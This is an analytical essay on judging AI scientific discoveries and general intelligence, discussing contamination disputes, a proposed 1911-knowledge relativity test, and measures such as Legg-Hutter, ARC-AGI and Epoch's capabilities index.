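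The best reply is that understanding can come after the proof. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) argues that if mathematicians came to understand the new ideas in all 372 of OpenAI's October results, they could use those ideas to do all sorts of new things. Aaronson was answering questions about whether the results have any practical use, but the point applies here too. Mathematicians have already begun to build on results found by AI. In May, OpenAI's model disproved a conjecture about distances between points, and according to Bloom's commentary in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, the disproof has given specialists in combinatorics a set of deep results from another field to work with. Leech and colleagues found a follow-up to the October result on the zeros within days of its release.

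Even an unreadable proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be useful, because many theorems assume the hypothesis is true and a proof would establish all of them.

Aaronson's argument works well for a paper of 60 or even 200 pages. It is weaker for the Riemann proof until somebody finds a much shorter version, which a model may well do. The medallists have a strong case about what companies should reward, since a company that wants headlines has little reason to spend months making a proof readable. Their objection is about adoption, because mathematicians can't easily build on a method they don't understand. The medallists don't deny that the models produced something new.

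### The dispute over a CRISPR-like system

In biology, it can be hard to establish even who found something first. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had a larger role in guiding the search than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it does not train Claude on user transcripts and that its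 biology team has no access to them.

Both accounts could be true. The databases are public, and two groups looking for unusual relatives of CRISPR might well find the same one independently, as often happens in science. In that case the finding was new to Claude but not to the Copenhagen team, a difference that Boden's two meanings of "new" capture.

Outsiders would need more evidence to settle the matter. Anthropic could test independence by rerunning the search with a model whose training ended before the Copenhagen team's first conversation with Claude. If that model found the same system from the same instructions, the conversations were not necessary to find it. A failure would be harder to interpret, since an older model may be weaker.

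That experiment wouldn't reveal how much people had contributed. If an Anthropic biologist told the agents which gene families to search and what an interesting result would look like, much of the discovery was in the instructions. If the biologist asked only for "something new", far more of it was Claude's. To judge the human contribution, readers would need a complete log of the prompts, including those for searches that found nothing, and a record of who picked this result out of everything the agents returned.

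Mathematicians have had similar disputes. When OpenAI announced in September that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium Prize Problem, mathematicians were already sharing rumours about where the proof came from. OpenAI denied all the allegations, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. A computer can check a mathematical result regardless of who found it, but the enzyme system's function was still unknown in early October, so both its origin and its value were unresolved.

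### A model that knows only what people knew in 1911

Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that would remove most doubts about independence. He suggests training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*. Albert Einstein completed the theory, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time, in 1915.

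The test would control for contamination, since no text from 1911 contains the finished theory. It would also be possible to mark objectively. General relativity predicts that a planet's orbit turns slightly on each trip around the Sun, by an angle of

$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{6\pi G M}{c^2 a(1-e^2)},$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ the Sun's mass, $c$ the speed of light, $a$ half the length of the orbit and $e$ a measure of how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury this adds up to about 43 seconds of arc per century. Astronomers already knew of that discrepancy in 1911, so a model could adjust a wrong theory until it gave the right number.

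The bending of starlight by the Sun would be a better check. In 1911, Einstein predicted a deflection of 0.83 arcseconds, but his finished theory of general relativity gives about 1.75. Nobody had yet measured the deflection, so a model that repeated the literature of its time would give an answer about half the correct size.

Several problems would remain even with a perfectly dated library. The person who asks for a new theory of gravity has already chosen the problem and knows it has a solution. If the model produced 10,000 theories, the researchers would recognise the right one because they had learned it at university, while Einstein had to work out which of several drafts to trust. The researchers could also keep adjusting the training until a run succeeded. To limit this, they could fix the prompt and the number of attempts in advance, and require the model to name its best theory.

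The cut-off date also affects how hard the test is. By 1911, Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces. Connecting the two would still be very hard for a model, but a cut-off of 1904, before special relativity, would make the test much harder.

Leaks are a practical difficulty. A scan of an old book may come with a modern introduction, and a library may list a 1950 reprint under its original date. A few pages of this kind could give away the central idea.

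A failure wouldn't prove much either, because there is far less text from before 1911 than current models train on. Researchers led from the University of Zurich have trained models called Ranke-4B on dated historical text, which ends at 1913 for the earliest version. They trained each model on about 80 billion tokens, or pieces of words, whereas frontier models train on trillions. The models have 4 billion adjustable parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the team built them for studying the past rather than for physics.

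A later cut-off would ease the shortage of text. For example, researchers could train a model on everything published up to 2015 and ask it about many problems that scientists have solved since. They could then measure a success rate instead of relying on a single famous case. However, filtering later material out of text from the modern internet would be harder than checking the dates of old books.

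## What do these comparisons establish about general intelligence?

General intelligence usually means being able to do many different things, including some that nobody prepared for. A model that derived general relativity from the physics of 1911 would have done one extremely hard thing. Anyone testing for general intelligence has to decide which tasks to include and how much each one counts, so a definition of it also serves as a rule for choosing tasks.

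### Every task a computer could set

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the broadest rule. It describes an agent, either a person or a program, that acts in an environment and receives observations and rewards. In one example, the agent earns a dollar each time it correctly guesses how many heads will come up in a toss of two coins. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will notice and change its guess.

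An agent's intelligence is then its total performance in all the environments that a computer could simulate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $E$ is the set of environments, and $\mu$ is one of them. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in $\mu$, which is at most 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment with $K(\mu) = 10$ counts $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as much as one with $K(\mu) = 20$.

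Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight to reward agents that prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10 next, although a more complicated formula also fits those numbers and gives 58.

Nobody can run this test, because no program can compute $K(\mu)$ in general, as *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) explains. The weights are a problem even in theory. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that.

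The length of a program also depends on the programming language. The rules of chess might take thousands of bits in an ordinary language, but someone could design a language with a two-bit command for chess, which would give chess a weight of at least $2^{-2}$, or a quarter. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, concluded that this dependence makes the measure "entirely subjective". Even a measure that includes every possible task therefore depends on a choice, because the language determines how much each task counts.

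### Tasks that people can do

Most other definitions start from human abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) asks whether a model matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. It scores models on ten equally weighted cognitive domains, taken from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

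The 57% is an average, so high scores in some domains make up for low scores in others. If Hendrycks and colleagues had multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them, GPT-5 would have scored zero. Adding makes sense if most tasks need only one or two of the abilities, while multiplying makes sense if most tasks need all ten at once.

People can also lack one of these abilities. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953, but still scored above average on IQ tests. Few people would say he had no general intelligence. But he needed other people's help for the rest of his life, so a model with the same gap might reason very well and still do poorly at a job.

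*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a series of performance levels instead of a single threshold for general intelligence. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system the 90th, and a "virtuoso" system the 99th. Breadth is assessed separately, and to count as general at a given level, a system has to reach that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks.

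The ladder usefully separates how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it can do well, but Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks to test. GPT-5.2 would count as competent on GDPval's office tasks but not on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. The percentiles also depend on which adults count as skilled. GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam, for example, changed with the group of test-takers it was compared to.

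### Learning something new

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence should not be measured by skill, because developers can reach almost any level of skill at a known task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. The tasks therefore have to be new to whoever takes the test, and should require only knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist.

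ARC Prize, the organisation Chollet co-founded to run the benchmarks, applies the same idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can". The series now has three versions:

| Version | What the solver does | Human reference | Best model by late November 2026 |
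|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Infers a rule from a few examples | Two testers scored 97% and 98% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Solves harder puzzles of the same kind | At least two people solved each puzzle | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Works out the rules and goal of a game by playing it | Median number of actions among people who finished each level | 100%, or 81.2% in the standard set-up |

The model scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, except for the 81.2%, which Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. The human references for the first two versions come from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

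ARC-AGI-3 went from almost unsolved to solved within a year. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model scored 0.51% when the benchmark launched in March and 7.78% in July. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in September, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in November.

Most people would not score 100% on the benchmark. A perfect score requires finishing every level of every game in no more actions than the median person who finished that level, and about half of those people needed at least as many as the median. ARC Prize had predicted that people would still finish the games more efficiently than AI even after models could finish them. But at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

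Astra looks less efficient when measured by cost. Its 99.9% run cost about $19,000. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the same money would have paid for nearly 1,500 human attempts.

A larger problem is that the score counts only actions inside the game. Chollet's definition also accounts for earlier practice, but outsiders don't know how many similar games a model's training included. The human testers had earlier experience too, and many had presumably played video games, though ARC Prize did not select them for skill at puzzles.

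#### What the model is allowed to remember

The 100% and the 81.2% in the table come from different set-ups. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% with these features and 70.3% without them, according to Faisal. Gemini 4 Argon scores 97.5% with them and 49.8% without them.

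OpenAI had complained about the standard set-up in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history.

The set-up with memory seems fairer for comparing models with people, because a person who makes a move remembers why, while a model in the standard set-up has only its notes. For comparisons between companies' models, the standard set-up has the advantage of being the same for everyone. ARC Prize now reports both, but still thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with notes alone.

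Some set-ups give the model more than memory. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happened, and use the program to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35%, partly because the researchers reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. Even so, the model could evidently do much more than its official score suggested.

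But the researchers had supplied a method for investigating an unfamiliar game, and the games partly test whether a system can find such a method itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings available to every customer but not software designed for the benchmark, which is a sensible distinction.

#### Narrow systems can do well too

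ARC Prize also runs competitions for systems that work offline on limited hardware. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with an open-weight language model and four modest graphics chips. Frieder attributes the result to many separate engineering choices rather than one breakthrough.

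Faisal also mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. A model that small, trained for puzzles, can presumably do little else, so a moderate score on ARC-AGI-2 is weak evidence of general intelligence. Astra's results are stronger evidence because the same model also writes software and proves theorems.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. It said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it points out that the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The next version of the benchmark, due in early 2027, will test whether models can come up with new ideas.

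### Is there one ability behind all the scores?

Another approach is to examine how scores on different tests correlate. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which is why psychologists can summarise many results in a single IQ score. Models' benchmark scores also tend to rise together, which allows Epoch AI to combine them in its Capabilities Index.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, sets out the formula behind the index. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

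$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big),$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns the difference into a score between 0 and 1. The slope $\alpha_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. If $\alpha_b = 1$, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty should score 73%, and a model one unit below it 27%.

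The formula fits well enough to be useful, but a common factor in the scores doesn't have to be intelligence. If children aged 5 to 15 all took a spelling test and a high-jump test, the scores would rise together because older children do better at both.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found something similar in results from a public leaderboard of open models. The standard psychological method produced one dominant factor, but it seemed mostly to reflect how large each model was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scores on two benchmarks correlate at 0.85 with each other and at 0.90 with model size. Among models of the same size, the correlation between the benchmarks would be

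$$\frac{0.85 - 0.90^2}{1 - 0.90^2} \approx 0.21.$$

Most of the apparent common ability would have disappeared. Kearns therefore built a model in which size affects several abilities and those abilities affect the scores. This model fitted the data better than the standard method and predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a rival method that computer scientists use.

This is good evidence against interpreting a common factor as a single mental faculty. The improvement may still be real, since a larger model may be better at almost everything. The evidence may also apply less to today's frontier models, which have improved through new training methods as well as size.

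#### The factor depends on the benchmarks

Lewis argues that a general factor exists partly because the test-takers resemble one another. Human brains are alike, and so are language models, but the two groups differ in which tasks are hard for them. If models took IQ tests, or people took the models' benchmarks, scores on different tasks would still tend to be correlated, but more weakly. Lewis suggests that a bat scientist might describe humans as having astonishing vision but terrible biosonar.

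The choice of benchmarks matters even when only models take them. Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public scores.

Lewis thinks the mix of benchmarks may also explain a well-known acceleration in the index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason before answering. But from 2024 onwards, researchers released many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and these separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. The index may therefore have shifted toward what the new models were good at.

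Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because the new benchmarks could be better and the acceleration could be real. METR's time horizons also grew faster in 2024, but Lewis argues that METR's tasks have a similar break between short, simple items and longer ones, so the two measures may share the same distortion.

#### Four abilities instead of one

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which had earlier placed groups of people on Epoch's scale, tried a different approach at the end of August 2026. It gave each model and each human group four abilities, and let the data determine how much each benchmark draws on each ability. In the formula, a weighted sum of the four abilities replaces the single capability:

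$$\alpha_b C_m \;\longrightarrow\; a_{b1}\theta_{m1} + a_{b2}\theta_{m2} + a_{b3}\theta_{m3} + a_{b4}\theta_{m4}.$$

Each $\theta$ is the strength of one ability and each $a$ is how much the benchmark depends on it. The Lab named the abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most.

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | The best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
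| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Older question-answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Below people, but only older models took most of these tests |

The version with four abilities predicted held-out scores much better than the version with one. This is a good reason to doubt that a single number can give a ranking of models and people that holds for every kind of task.

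The exact positions are much less certain. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, so the Lab had to add assumptions to get a single set of ability estimates. One assumption is that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything. Researchers rarely test experts on simple puzzles, so the experts' lead in fluid intelligence probably depends a lot on that assumption. In four of the ten runs, the best models were below even the average person on this ability.

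The clearest result is that the models lead in science, with a probability the Lab puts at 85% to 95%, depending on which human group they are compared with. But the Lab notes that these benchmarks reward broad recall more than the ability to do science.

The weighted sum also lets one ability compensate for another, much as Hendrycks and colleagues' average does. The Lab tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge. It therefore remains unclear whether strong scientific knowledge can make up for weaker agentic skills in an actual job.

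### How big is the gap?

Lewis argues that even if everyone agreed on one general ability, nobody could measure it in equal units. Each degree Celsius adds roughly the same amount of heat, but no one knows whether going from 40% to 50% on a benchmark is the same gain in ability as going from 80% to 90%. An index built from benchmark scores doesn't solve this, because the S-shaped curve in its formula determines the spacing between models. Lewis notes that a clipped straight line fits the data about as well, and it would space the models differently.

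METR's time horizon has the same problem, even though it is measured in real units of time. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 has one of 719. If each extra minute were an equal gain in ability, the 426-minute step between these two versions would be larger than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, which few people would accept. Taking the logarithm of the time horizon gives a more plausible picture that looks much like Epoch's index, but using the logarithm is a choice about how to draw the chart.

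GPT-5's score of 57% on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues doesn't mean that it was 57% of the way to general intelligence. The remaining points could be far easier or far harder to gain than the earlier ones.

Lewis's argument is less of a problem for claims about order, because stretching a scale unevenly doesn't change who is ahead. A finding that models have passed a human group on some ability can therefore still hold. Forecasts are more vulnerable because they can depend on the scale's spacing. The Lab projected that models would reach domain experts in fluid intelligence by spring 2027. It did this by extending a straight line on a scale whose spacing comes partly from its formula, so the same scores might give a different date on another equally defensible scale.

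Lewis recommends asking about specific effects instead, such as how many cyberattacks involve AI or what happens to employment. These are better questions for most practical purposes, but their answers don't show whether a system is generally intelligent. A very intelligent system might have little economic effect if it were slow, expensive or illegal to use.

### Do current models have general intelligence?

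In a comment in *Nature* in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that these comparisons do establish that AI systems have general intelligence. They take general intelligence to mean enough breadth and depth of ability, without requiring perfection, mastery of every field, or a mind that works like a human one. They point out that no individual person can do everything that humans can do, and that we judge other people's intelligence from what they say and do.

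A human expert easily passes this test, which is a strength, because many tougher definitions would exclude every person who has ever lived. But it is hard to know what would fail it. If every weakness counts as a harmless gap of the kind that people also have, no result could count against the claim of general intelligence.

A broad failure on unfamiliar tasks that ordinary people can handle would be a reasonable objection to Chen and colleagues' conclusion. ARC-AGI-3 seemed to show such a failure in March 2026, when the best model scored 0.51%. The set-up caused part of that failure, but by OpenAI's own account, its two settings only tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score in July, leaving it far from human performance. Astra has since closed this gap, so the case for Chen and colleagues' conclusion is stronger now than when they published it. Odd blind spots like those Humanity's First Exam found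 are a weaker objection, because people have them too, as optical illusions show.

#### General but uneven

Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, prefers the term "Jagged AGI" for Claude Fable 5.2. The model handled a wide range of tasks with little trouble. It turned a small keyboard with a few lights into a games console without public instructions, and it drafted a business plan that would have impressed him if a team of MBA students had written it.

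The unevenness was mostly in taste and judgement. When Mollick asked for an engaging version of a famously difficult literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, Fable produced an accurate website that Mollick called "a brutal slog". Its next attempt was a childish game about ringing bells. Fable could fix each problem in minutes after Mollick complained, but it had not identified any of them unprompted.

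Mollick's definition of AGI covers most intellectual work done on a computer. No single person would meet it, because people specialize: a good tax lawyer, for example, is usually a poor programmer. The definition is a reasonable standard for deciding how much work a model could take over, but too high a standard for deciding whether something has general intelligence.

The Auden test would also be fairer with a human comparison. Mollick admits that vague instructions may have caused some of the trouble, and a web designer given the same brief might also have produced something dull. If several designers noticed the problem before showing their work and Fable still didn't, that would support Mollick's view. If Fable began to catch such problems at least as often as the designers, the main reason for calling it jagged would be gone.

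#### Success is not enough

Chollet argues that even complete success on familiar kinds of task wouldn't show general intelligence, because preparation could explain it. Other critics used the ARC-AGI-3 results to make a similar point. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the model's 7.8% score "scandalous" in July. A reader commenting there added that even 100% would be "irrelevant", because developers reach such scores by training models on large collections of similar games.

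Chollet and the commenter are right that success doesn't always reflect intelligence. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a stranger offers someone twenty $10 notes, one at a time. Saying yes wins the note in every round except the thirteenth, when it gets the player shot. A foolish player may survive that round by saying no, whereas an intelligent one says yes and dies.

Luck of this kind averages out over thousands of tasks, so it can't explain why Astra does well at so many. Preparation can explain at least part of that success. But anyone who discounts a model's success because of earlier practice should also discount human expertise. An experienced doctor recognises a disease because of years spent seeing similar cases, and nobody takes that as evidence against the doctor's intelligence.

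The objection is fair if it concerns how well a model handles tasks it hasn't practiced. A doctor who moves to a country with unfamiliar diseases can learn about them from a few cases. To show the same ability, a model should do well on a new kind of task on its first attempt, or after about as much practice as a person would need. By that standard, scores at a benchmark's launch are more informative than scores six months later, when developers have had time to train on similar tasks.

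The launch of ARC Prize's next version could provide such a test, but only if its designers choose the format without first checking which ideas defeat current models. Otherwise a low score at launch would partly reflect that selection. They could commit to a format in advance, give models and untrained people the same first attempt, and publish the result whatever it is. If models matched people on several formats chosen this way, Chollet would have much less reason to attribute their success to preparation. If models failed on most of the formats while ordinary people succeeded, Chen and colleagues would have to explain why models they consider generally intelligent keep needing practice that people don't.
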